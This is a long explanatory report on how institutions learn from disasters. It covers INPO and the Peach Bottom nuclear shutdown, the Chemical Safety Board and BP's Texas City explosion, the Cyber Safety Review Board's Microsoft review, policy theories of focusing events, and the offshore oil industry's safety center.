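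Both organizations had missed that control room staff were sleeping on duty. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that staff had done so periodically for at least five months before the plant closed in March 1987, so they were already doing it at about the time INPO raised the grade. Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the shifts more professional, told the company's managers without success and then went to the NRC. The agency received the information on March 24, and a week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running.

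The NRC's notice and Pate's letter both trace the shutdown order to the reports of sleeping operators, although *Changing Business as Usual* says INPO's concerns prompted it. The oil spill inquiry also says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received a 5 after the December 1985 evaluation and was still operating more than a year later.

After the shutdown, the company asked INPO to form a panel of five industry advisers. But in August it sent the NRC a recovery plan that it had not properly reviewed with them. Pate warned a board committee that the plan might win the NRC's approval without changing how the company managed its nuclear plants. The company blamed the plant's staff. INPO blamed the head office, and the NRC also rejected the company's explanation. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. At the end of another visit in October, the chief executive asked, in effect,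 why INPO was still telling him about problems when he had just reorganized the company.

INPO then asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, but after a long telephone call with Pate it let an INPO manager read the files. The files held about seven inches of interviews and related papers, with no written analysis. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

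In the letter, Pate called the situation an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and said that moving the same managers into different jobs would not change the company. He also objected that the company, to satisfy the NRC, was adding so many monitors, committees and outside advisers that they would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. A regulator's demands can lead a company to add people who check the work without improving the people who do it, and experienced operators are well placed to notice this.

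Pate asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the utilities that co-owned the plant and the NRC's chairman. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, so this was a severe sanction. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, saying it raised no new substantive issues, and resigned five days later. The chief executive retired in April, and Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group, attributes his departure directly to INPO's criticism.

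The NRC kept the plant closed for two years. In 1988 it proposed fining the company $1.25 million, and it fined individual operators for the first time, seeking $500 to $1,000 from each of 33 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. In a letter that September, the NRC (1988) agreed that the company's penalty was the largest ever for a utility. After the shutdown, the agency allowed its staff to inspect plants without warning, according to the General Accounting Office's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart. A company spokesman said the shutdown cost $300 million.

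INPO understood Philadelphia Electric's problems more than two years before the NRC shut down the company's plant, but it could not make the company deal with them while the plant was running. Its criticism became much more powerful once the plant was closed and the company was paying about $5 million a month for replacement electricity. The case made INPO feared within the industry, but it is also good evidence that INPO needed the NRC.

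### The case against INPO

Secrecy is the most obvious objection to INPO. The NTSB publishes its evidence, but people who live near a nuclear plant can't find out what grade INPO gave it. Pennsylvania's governor spent months trying to get information about Peach Bottom, and in September 1988 the state ordered INPO and the company that ran the plant to release their files. The company appealed, but in February 1989, two months before the vote on restarting the plant, it agreed to give the state access to confidential material.

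INPO's supporters can reply that secrecy makes people more candid. A manager will probably tell visiting engineers more about a plant's weaknesses if the conversation won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, so the secrecy isn't total. These are decent reasons for keeping interviews and draft findings private, but weaker reasons for hiding the lessons. NASA publishes its aviation reports with the names removed, whereas INPO shares its anonymized lessons only within the industry.

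Another objection is that the industry controls its own inspector, since INPO's board consists mainly of utility chief executives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently. INPO's defenders answer that chief executives have good reason to want strict inspections of other companies' plants. INPO also doesn't lobby for nuclear power, and its peer evaluators can't inspect their own employer. Industry funding also lets INPO match utility salaries and hire experts whom a government agency might struggle to afford.

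This defense is strongest when one company is performing worse than the others, as at Peach Bottom. It is weaker when every company has the same fault and fixing it would be expensive for all of them. The board members' common interest could then lead them to leave the fault alone, which an outside investigator or regulator has less reason to do.

The most serious objection is that INPO works only because a regulator stands behind it. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a case in which electric utilities policed themselves without one. Political opposition had blocked federal and state rules on toxic ash from power plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency deferred to an industry group's voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The companies' technical skill and concern for their reputation were not enough to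 prevent this, though the case doesn't show what would happen to INPO without the NRC, because the hazard was different and the industry group was much weaker.

INPO's supporters largely accept this point. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill inquiry, called INPO a great success, but as a complement to government regulation rather than a substitute for it. The NRC in turn depends on INPO, most clearly to accredit training.

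### Fewer inspections and new companies

In 2026 the NRC began to reduce its role in this arrangement. On March 25 its commissioners approved changes to routine inspections. Together with savings from 2025 and proposed savings in security inspections, these changes would cut inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). On April 3 the commissioners approved a new approach to security inspections that would use about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

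Some of the changes affect learning from mistakes. The NRC's staff had proposed combining its engineering inspections into a single annual one, which would have cut the time spent on them from 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners went further and approved one inspection every three years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). They kept a separate team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems. *Inspection Procedure Changes*, by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, explains that this inspection will also take place every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope.

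The NRC says that plants have performed well for 25 years and that some of its inspections used a lot of staff time but found very little. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, also has great confidence in INPO. He told Camacho that its examinations were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The plants' record is a fair reason to inspect less, but they achieved it while both organizations were watching them closely, so we can't tell from it how well INPO would do with less help from the NRC.

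INPO also faces many new companies that have never run a reactor. Of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot program for new reactor designs, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers in April 2026. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy were open to taking part but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy didn't say whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics didn't reply to Camacho's questions.

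The newcomers have understandable reasons to wait. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and some of the new reactors are tiny. Aalo wanted to see how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors before also accepting INPO's framework. Some developers worry about revealing their designs, so INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements. A start-up may also see INPO mainly as a cost, because it has no operating plant for INPO to make more reliable.

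These companies still share the rest of the industry's fate, and Place has warned that an accident at a newcomer's plant would create problems for everyone. But the pressures that make utilities comply are still weaker on a company with no plant to insure, no grade to explain and no standing among the other chief executives. Some of the pilot companies are also seeking authorization from the Department of Energy rather than a license from the NRC. The federal training rule, which leads many new operators to seek INPO accreditation, applies to companies using the NRC's usual licensing routes.

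INPO has made some progress since April. On July 21 TerraPower announced that it had become the first advanced reactor company to join as an operating member, according to Nuclear News. TerraPower was already in the supplier program but is not one of the nine pilot companies. It is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming with an NRC construction permit and plans to apply for an operating license by March 2028, so it is much closer to being an ordinary utility.

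Other developers are moving faster. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five reactor designs reached criticality, a sustained nuclear chain reaction, between June and early November. In January, Place said INPO had not yet decided what support to offer reactors in the Department of Energy's pilot program, but he expected to talk to their owners once the reactors became commercial.

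## What happened when the NTSB was copied for chemicals and cybersecurity?

Congress copied the NTSB for chemical accidents in 1990 by creating the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which was still operating in November 2026 although the White House had tried six times to close it. President Joe Biden copied the NTSB more loosely for cyberattacks in 2021 with the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which lost all its members in January 2025 with its fourth review unfinished.

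| | NTSB | CSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Members | Five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Up to five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | About 15 unpaid officials and company executives |
| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas and entry to sites | Subpoenas and entry to sites | None |
| Annual budget | $145 million | About $14 million | None of its own |
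| Who must answer its recommendations | The transportation secretary, within 90 days | The Environmental Protection Agency and the labor secretary, within 180 days | Nobody |

### Seven years without money

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, after several disasters in the chemical industry. In December 1984 gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following summer a leak from the same company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Explosions killed 23 workers at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, in October 1989 and 17 at an ARCO plant in nearby Channelview in July 1990.

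Lawmakers modeled the Chemical Safety Board closely on the NTSB. AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)* explains that they barred every other agency and official from directing the board's investigations. They let it issue subpoenas and enter plants, but gave it no power to make safety rules for the industry or fine anyone. They also kept its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, as they had for the NTSB.

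Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) to keep accident investigations out of regulators' hands, but did not fund it, and for seven years the board existed only on paper. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed to leave it unfunded and have two regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), investigate chemical accidents together. Congress gave the CSB $4 million for fiscal 1998, and the board opened in January of that year.

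### Texas City, March 23, 2005

The board's best-known investigation concerned a BP refinery in Texas City, Texas. While restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline, workers pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for about three hours without letting any out. The gauge could measure only the bottom nine feet, and it showed the level slowly falling when the liquid had reached 158 feet. A separate alarm for high levels failed. As at Three Mile Island, the operators trusted an incorrect level reading.

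The liquid overflowed into a disposal system that ended in a stack open to the air, and it shot out of the top. The vapor caught fire, probably when it reached an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 others. Those killed were all contractors in or near temporary office trailers that BP had parked close to the unit.

The operators had departed from the start-up procedure, and an inquiry that looked only at the control room would have blamed them. The CSB looked further and found that the same stack had released flammable vapor in eight earlier incidents, that the operators had probably been exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and that BP had ordered budget cuts at the refinery despite its poor condition. BP's managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, which mostly reflects slips and falls and is a poor guide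 to the risk of an explosion.

The board also criticized the regulator, OSHA, which had cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 and then dropped the citation. OSHA had also rarely carried out the long, technical inspections that might have found such faults. A joint investigation by OSHA and the EPA, the arrangement the Clinton administration had wanted, would have required OSHA to criticize itself.

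The CSB published its final report two years after the explosion, but it made its most urgent recommendations within months. In August 2005 it asked BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries. BP agreed and chose James Baker, a former secretary of state, to lead it. The board also asked the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that writes technical standards, to keep trailers away from dangerous equipment, and later to limit worker fatigue. The institute issued standards on both. OSHA began a national program of refinery inspections in 2007.

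This is a good record for a body that can't give orders, and the recommendations reached refineries that had never had such an accident. Their effect on BP is less clear. In 2009 OSHA proposed fining BP $87 million, mostly for failing to correct hazards at Texas City that it had promised to fix after the explosion.

### Dust, valves and empty seats

The CSB has made roughly 1,000 recommendations and closed more than four-fifths of them. Many went to a single company or a standards committee. It has had more trouble with regulators, especially when it wants a new national rule. In 2006 the board counted 281 combustible dust fires and explosions that had killed 119 people over 25 years, and it asked OSHA for a general standard. In 2008 a dust explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery killed 14 workers. OSHA started work on a rule the next year and dropped it from its agenda in 2017.

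A newer case concerns valves that staff can close from a safe distance during a fire or leak. The CSB links the lack of these valves to three disasters in 2019. It repeated its warning in November 2026, when its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). The NTSB, an older and much larger board, has also had difficulty getting its recommendations adopted, as in its long campaign for ADS-B In.

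The CSB caused some of its own troubles. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticized it for not investigating many of the accidents covered by the law. The board could hardly have investigated them all with a few dozen employees, but it had also failed to write a rule requiring companies to report their accidents, which Congress had asked for in 1990. Instead, it relied heavily on news reports to learn of them. It issued the rule in 2020, after a federal court ordered it to. According to AllGov, the CSB responded to the GAO's criticism in 2010 by starting to assess smaller accidents with serious consequences and collect the results for later studies.

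The members also quarreled. Rafael Moure-Eraso, who became chairman in 2010, resigned in 2015 after a congressional investigation into his management. Experienced investigators had left, and reports were taking years. The CSB did not finish its work on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout until 2016, partly because the rig's owner, Transocean, had fought its subpoenas. A federal appeals court upheld the subpoenas in 2014, so the board could enforce them, but only slowly.

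The law protects CSB members from removal, but it can't make a president nominate them, and presidents and the Senate later let seats go unfilled. From May 2020 until early 2022, the board had only one of its five members. That member could legally approve reports alone, with no colleagues to disagree, and a backlog of unfinished investigations built up until new members arrived and cleared it.

### Six attempts to close the CSB

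President Donald Trump proposed to eliminate the CSB in each budget of his first term and again in May 2025. The law firm Fisher Phillips quotes the administration's complaint that the board "recommends policies that they have no authority to create or enforce." No investigation board, including the NTSB, has the authority to create or enforce the policies it recommends. The administration wanted the CSB to use its $844,145 emergency fund to shut down. The board then requested a budget of zero dollars, The Spokesman-Review reported.

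The law firm Fisher Phillips thought the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) was unlikely to survive with Republicans in control of both chambers of Congress. The president can't disband the board without a change in the law, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) points out, so he had to ask Congress to stop funding it. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill with $14.4 million for the board, while the House version had $8.2 million, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*.

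Congress settled on $14 million for the CSB, to last until September 30, 2026. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the bill passed in January by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. It also counts five requests under Trump to eliminate the agency, all of which Congress had refused. Trump signed the bill (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026). The bill also funded several large departments, so few lawmakers can have voted mainly with the CSB in mind. A small agency may be safer in a bill like this, because its opponents would have to reject everything else in the bill to get rid of it.

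The sixth attempt to defund the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) was its *Budget Request FY 2027*, which has one page of substance and again proposes $0. On May 26, 2026, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The CSB investigated, and the local congresswoman, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, called on the administration to fund the board, according to OPB (2026). By late August, investigators had found that an inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, AP's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reported. Someone had detected the danger, as at Davis-Besse, but the warning did not prevent the deaths.

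The board also kept publishing. In September it explained a furnace explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania, where 11 safeguards that relied on people following procedures had all failed to keep flammable gas out of the furnace (Occupational Health &amp; Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026)). Its November warning about valves came almost two months after the $14 million was due to run out. The CSB therefore still exists in law and still operates, on about a tenth of the NTSB's budget, but it has to defend its existence every year. That must make it harder to hire investigators for work that takes years to learn.

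### A cyber board without an act of Congress

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, an American company with thousands of customers. They also used a flaw in a Microsoft product, and stole information from federal bodies including the Treasury and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. People in cybersecurity had wanted their own version of the NTSB for decades, and President Biden ordered one five months after the hack was discovered.

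Section 5 of his order, in the Federal Register (2021), required the secretary of homeland security to set up the CSRB. Its first review was to cover the SolarWinds intrusion, with recommendations due within 90 days. The secretary would decide every two years whether to extend the board. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chartered the board in September 2021 and announced it the following February in its *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022).

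Creating the CSRB by executive order was quick, but a president can't use such an order to appropriate money or grant subpoena power. ProPublica reported that the board had no dedicated budget or full-time staff. Eight of its 15 members came from government agencies and seven from the private sector, and all kept their regular jobs. Rob Silvers, a DHS undersecretary, chaired the board, and a Google executive was his deputy.

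The board's first review, in July 2022, covered a serious flaw in Log4j, free software used in millions of computers. The members found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and made 19 recommendations. The second review, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over an employee's phone number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules against this trick, and its chairwoman credited the board. Herr (2024), in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, told senators that the effect of other recommendations was much harder to judge, because companies rarely disclose what they have changed and agencies may have been responding to the attacks rather than to the board's advice.

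### Microsoft's stolen key

The board's third review made its reputation. Microsoft had not noticed anything when, in June 2023, State Department security staff saw something odd in the records of who was reading the department's email. The staff had paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs and had written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi".

Chinese hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft used to certify that a user had logged in, which let them forge these certificates. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open government and business mailboxes too. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, at 22 organizations, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

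The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board interviewed other cloud companies and found that they used protections Microsoft lacked. It also found that Microsoft had misinformed the public in September 2023, when it announced how the hackers had probably stolen the key they used. By November Microsoft had admitted to the board that the announcement was inaccurate, but it didn't publish a correction until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had pursued 46 theories and still didn't know how the hackers got the key.

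The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to publish a reform plan with dates and to consider delaying new features until security had improved. It also asked all cloud companies to stop charging extra for basic logs like those that had exposed the attack. Microsoft promised to carry out every recommendation. Nadella told the whole company that if security conflicted with another priority, the answer was "Do Security".

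Few NTSB reports have led so large a company to act so quickly, and the CSRB did it without a subpoena. But Microsoft cooperated fully, and it had good reason to, because the victims included some of its most important government customers. Herr had urged Congress to make the board track its recommendations, as the NTSB does, but within ten months of the report the board had no members left to check whether Microsoft had kept its promises.

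### Why the CSRB never reviewed SolarWinds

The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, which Biden had created it to study. DHS leaders, with the White House's agreement, had it review Log4j instead. Silvers told ProPublica that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that the board should review something with more left to learn. DHS also called the 90-day deadline "unachievable".

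The GAO at first disagreed, and its draft report recommended that DHS direct the board to do the review. DHS objected, and the final version listed the requirement as fully implemented, based on the Log4j report and a secret review by the National Security Council. The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds once outside its footnotes. The GAO had not seen the secret review but had interviewed people who worked on it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) kept one recommendation about the CSRB, that DHS document what it was doing to improve the board's operations. That recommendation was still open in November 2024.

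A Microsoft whistleblower had told ProPublica that the company knew about the flaw used in the SolarWinds attack and refused to deal with it. None of the government's published reports had mentioned this. Senator Ron Wyden thought that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 theft. DHS replied that the two attacks were quite different, which is a fair point about the technical flaws. But in 2024 the board mainly criticized Microsoft's attitude to security, and if investigators had interviewed the company's engineers in 2022, they would have had a reasonable chance of finding the same attitude.

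Wyden suspected that the board had avoided reviewing SolarWinds because it would have had to document negligence by the government, whose officials held most of the board's seats. Herr mentioned this possibility and another, that the board could not have obtained the evidence without subpoenas, but he called both speculative. Neither explanation would have been plausible for an independent board with subpoena power.

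Microsoft complained about the other half of the board, its private-sector members. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected to having competitors on a board that was judging his company, and warned that other companies might be less cooperative. Three private-sector members, including the deputy chair from Google, and three government members had stepped aside from the Microsoft review. The recusals addressed much of Smith's complaint, but the review lost some of the people who knew most about cloud computing.

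DHS accepted that the board needed more power. In April 2023 it published *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, which would have made the board permanent, with its own funding, full-time staff and limited subpoena power. Two-thirds of the members could have started a review without waiting for the president or the secretary. The Biden administration supported the bill, but by mid-2024 nobody in Congress had introduced it.

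Tarah Wheeler, a cybersecurity executive who had co-written a Harvard report on how a cyber NTSB should work, wanted a fully independent agency. She told ProPublica that DHS had adopted none of her group's recommendations. Silvers answered that a new agency would be very expensive, take years to build and draw scarce experts away from the rest of government. A volunteer board cost less than an agency would have, but its members were easier to dismiss.

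### Salt Typhoon and the dismissals

In December 2024 the CSRB announced that its next review would cover Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. In January 2025, days after Trump's inauguration, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB's. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, spoke of "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*.

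Katie Moussouris, one of the dismissed members, told Axios that the review was still at an early stage and that any successors would probably have to start from scratch (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). The interview notes would survive, but in her experience only someone who had been in the room could turn them into a report. The NTSB also loses board members when administrations change, but its investigators stay and finish the work.

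Four Democratic senators asked for the board's return later in 2025. The new homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had also repeatedly asked in public why the government didn't know more about Salt Typhoon. Trump had left Biden's order in force, but by September 2025 he had appointed no new members (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). The FCC meanwhile withdrew safeguards it had adopted because of the attacks. In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed voluntary standards for telecommunications companies in their place (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

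### What the copies left out

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) was better protected than the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), most obviously because an act of Congress created it. The administration wanted to eliminate both boards in 2025. It could dismiss the CSRB's members in a day, but it had to ask Congress to defund the CSB, and Congress refused. The act did not guarantee a working board, however. The CSB went without an appropriation for its first seven years, and even after it was funded, it later fell to one member because vacancies were left unfilled.

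The CSRB also involved industry at the wrong stage, giving company executives votes on its conclusions, whereas the NTSB lets companies help only with the facts. The CSRB needed the executives' knowledge because it had no budget for its own experts, and this led fairly directly to the conflicts of interest.

Jeff Greene, who led the team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the board, thinks the board's biggest design mistake was its closeness to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps companies during an attack. The board's reports went to the secretary through CISA's director. During Salt Typhoon, companies worried that anything they told CISA in an emergency would end up in the review. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it wouldn't. The companies were more comfortable talking to the FBI. An airplane crash is over when the NTSB arrives,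 but hackers may still be inside a network when a review begins, and a review that frightens the victims can do harm. Greene would wait until the attack is contained before starting a review.

A cyber board would also need work between major attacks. Greene would have the CSRB's support staff follow up on recommendations and study trends, as the NTSB's staff do, and he warns against looking for incidents just to seem active. He thinks the CSRB made this mistake when it reviewed Lapsus$, because the industry already knew the group well. The CSB, by contrast, always had more accidents than its staff could investigate.

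The CSRB can also be judged more patiently, since the NTSB itself took about 50 years to reach its present form, as Herr reminded senators. On this view, the CSRB was a first attempt, and its Microsoft report was a good reason to make a second. Lawmakers have started on one. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a September 2026 bill for a cyber and AI board with subpoena power and five Senate-confirmed members. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill for a similar board that followed in November.

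## Why do some disasters leave a lasting institution and others only rules?

A rule can stay in force for decades once a government has written it, but a standing learning institution needs money, staff and political support every year, including years when hardly anyone remembers the disaster. The conditions for creating such an institution therefore differ from the conditions for keeping it running. Political scientists have written much more about how disasters bring about change than about which changes last.

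### Two theories of sudden change

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called them "focusing events" because they are sudden, harmful events that draw public and political attention to a problem. The public learns of such an event at the same time as officials and companies, so they have no time to play it down first. People who already wanted a change then have a short time to push for it.

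People who want a change need to have it ready before a disaster. Birkland took the idea of focusing events from John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, an available solution and a favorable political mood come together. A disaster supplies only the problem. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) uses the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example. Congress soon passed the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions conservatives had wanted for years. The commission on the attacks started work more than a year later, and by the time it reported, the government had also opened the Department of Homeland Security.

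Birkland originally expected people to learn from disasters what had really caused them. In 2019 he called this theory "at best incomplete", because people can interpret the same event to suit themselves. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry told Congress that the plant's backup systems had worked and that the accident was a success. Lawmakers also choose from the measures within their power. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security.

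Official inquiries can go wrong too. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that many reports on the lessons of a disaster exist mainly to prove that somebody in authority has done something. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy) found that emergency responders could identify lessons fairly easily, but that the lessons tended to be "isolated and perishable". These are good arguments for a permanent body, but they don't explain how to create one.

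Birkland's theory barely addresses permanence. He looked for an event's effects in the two years after it. According to the Simons Center's (2012) summary of his later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, he studied changes in how people understand a problem, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances. A new rule and a new agency can both count as changes in the law, and two years is too short to tell whether either will last. Two years after each was created, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had no money and INPO still faced challenges to its authority from some of its members.

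In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy on a subject changes little for long periods, then changes in a burst. A small group of officials, companies and specialists controls the policy for as long as everyone else considers the subject technical and harmless. If the subject gets a bad reputation, other politicians and agencies take it up, the group loses control, and the policy changes rapidly. A new arrangement then settles in, and policy again changes little.

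American nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. The Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress once ran it. Baumgartner and Jones found that this arrangement had collapsed by 1974, and that the prospects for civilian nuclear power had mostly disappeared too. By their account, Three Mile Island sped up a decline that was already at least five years old. The industry had already lost its protectors by then, which probably helps explain why the utilities felt so threatened in 1979.

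Baumgartner and Jones expect institutions created in a burst of public attention to outlast that attention. They expect this of institutions in general, so their theory doesn't explain why the CSB is still working while the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) is not.

### An INPO for oil

On April 20, 2010, BP lost control of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, killing 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. A month later President Barack Obama created the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a one-off inquiry that had about six months and no subpoena power. It concluded that BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, had made management mistakes so serious that they cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry.

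As with Three Mile Island, a similar accident had happened elsewhere before Macondo. In August 2009 a well off Australia blew out after its cement seal failed, and leaked for more than two months. Halliburton cemented both wells. At Macondo, a pressure test showed that the cement had failed, but the workers misread it. BP had been reforming its American refineries since the Texas City explosion, and an independent expert reported on its progress every year, but his job did not cover drilling rigs.

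The oil spill commission considered whether the oil industry could build its own INPO and invited two INPO officials to a meeting in August 2010. Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility with a nuclear plant, said of his own industry that "we sink or swim together", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. The commission thought the same was true of oil companies. After the spill, the government had halted all deepwater drilling in the Gulf, including by companies not involved in the accident.

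The commission gave other reasons in *Changing Business as Usual*. The industry could easily afford an institute, and government inspectors were unlikely ever to match its technical knowledge. The seabed belongs to the public, so the government could require every company that wanted to drill there to join. There was also good evidence that the companies could do better. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

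The commission also warned against copying INPO exactly. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, whereas oil companies keep moving to new sites and adopting new technology. The oil industry ranges from global corporations to small independent drillers, and its members have more trade secrets to protect from one another. Executives also worried that cooperating on safety might expose them to antitrust claims. The commission didn't think these problems ruled out an oil institute. It pointed out that the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, and it suggested that the institute could begin by inspecting the riskiest operations.

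Insurance was another difference. It helps keep utilities in INPO, but an offshore oil company had less to lose by staying out of a safety institute because federal law capped its liability for damages from a spill. The cap was $75 million, on top of cleanup costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a regulation. Congress considered raising it to as much as $10 billion, but smaller companies feared they couldn't afford the premiums, and the effort stalled.

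The commission called it essential to keep the new institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is the industry's main lobbying group and also writes many of its safety standards. The government had often turned those standards into regulations. Industry officials told the commission that the standards increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. For years the API had also opposed a rule that would require every offshore operator to set up a full safety management system.

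The commission also wanted a stronger regulator. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (Graham and Reilly, 2011), the commission's co-chairs asked Congress to create an independent offshore safety agency by statute. They wanted its head to serve a fixed term that would run from one presidency into the next, and industry fees to pay for the agency.

### What the oil industry built instead

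The oil industry responded with the Center for Offshore Safety, which the API announced in 2011. According to ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety*, the API's standards and certification arm would run the center, and INPO was one of several models for it. The API pointed out that this arm had separate funding and outside accreditation, but the commission had wanted a body entirely outside the API.

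Members of the center must have regular audits of their safety management systems and share the results. At first only deepwater operators could be full members, but in 2015 the center opened membership to every company working in US offshore waters. By May 2016 it had 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment suppliers. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* (2016) praised the center but said it was not independent of the API's lobbying role. The report also suggested that the cost of membership and audits might be discouraging companies from joining. It recommended a single independent safety organization that companies would have to join to work offshore.

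Charlie Williams, then the center's director, replied that its members already accounted for a significant share of offshore work and that other companies could use its tools too, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). That is a fair point about the tools, but a company that uses them without joining avoids the audits, and at INPO the inspections are much of what makes companies change.

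Seven years later the National Academies found that the industry had considerably improved how it managed the risk of a catastrophe, including through higher standards and better equipment for capping a deepwater well. But they found little evidence that companies were working together on safety culture, according to *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico Offshore Oil* (Blatt, 2023). Companies had also been slow to share information about near misses, apparently because they feared legal liability. The offshore industry has no equivalent of the legal protection that aviation companies get when they share such information.

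The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy compared the center's safety figures with the regulator's. Members accounted for 78 percent of offshore oil and gas activity in 2024, but the center's reports included only 3 of the 12 deaths in occupational accidents from 2020 to 2024. Several of the deaths left out happened at non-members' facilities, but at least one happened during work for a member. Only two drilling contractors belonged to the center, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not one of them.

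The center was still running in August 2025, when its director, Russell Holmes, wrote that its accounts of real incidents had led to measurable improvements in safety. But it is much weaker than the body the commission wanted.

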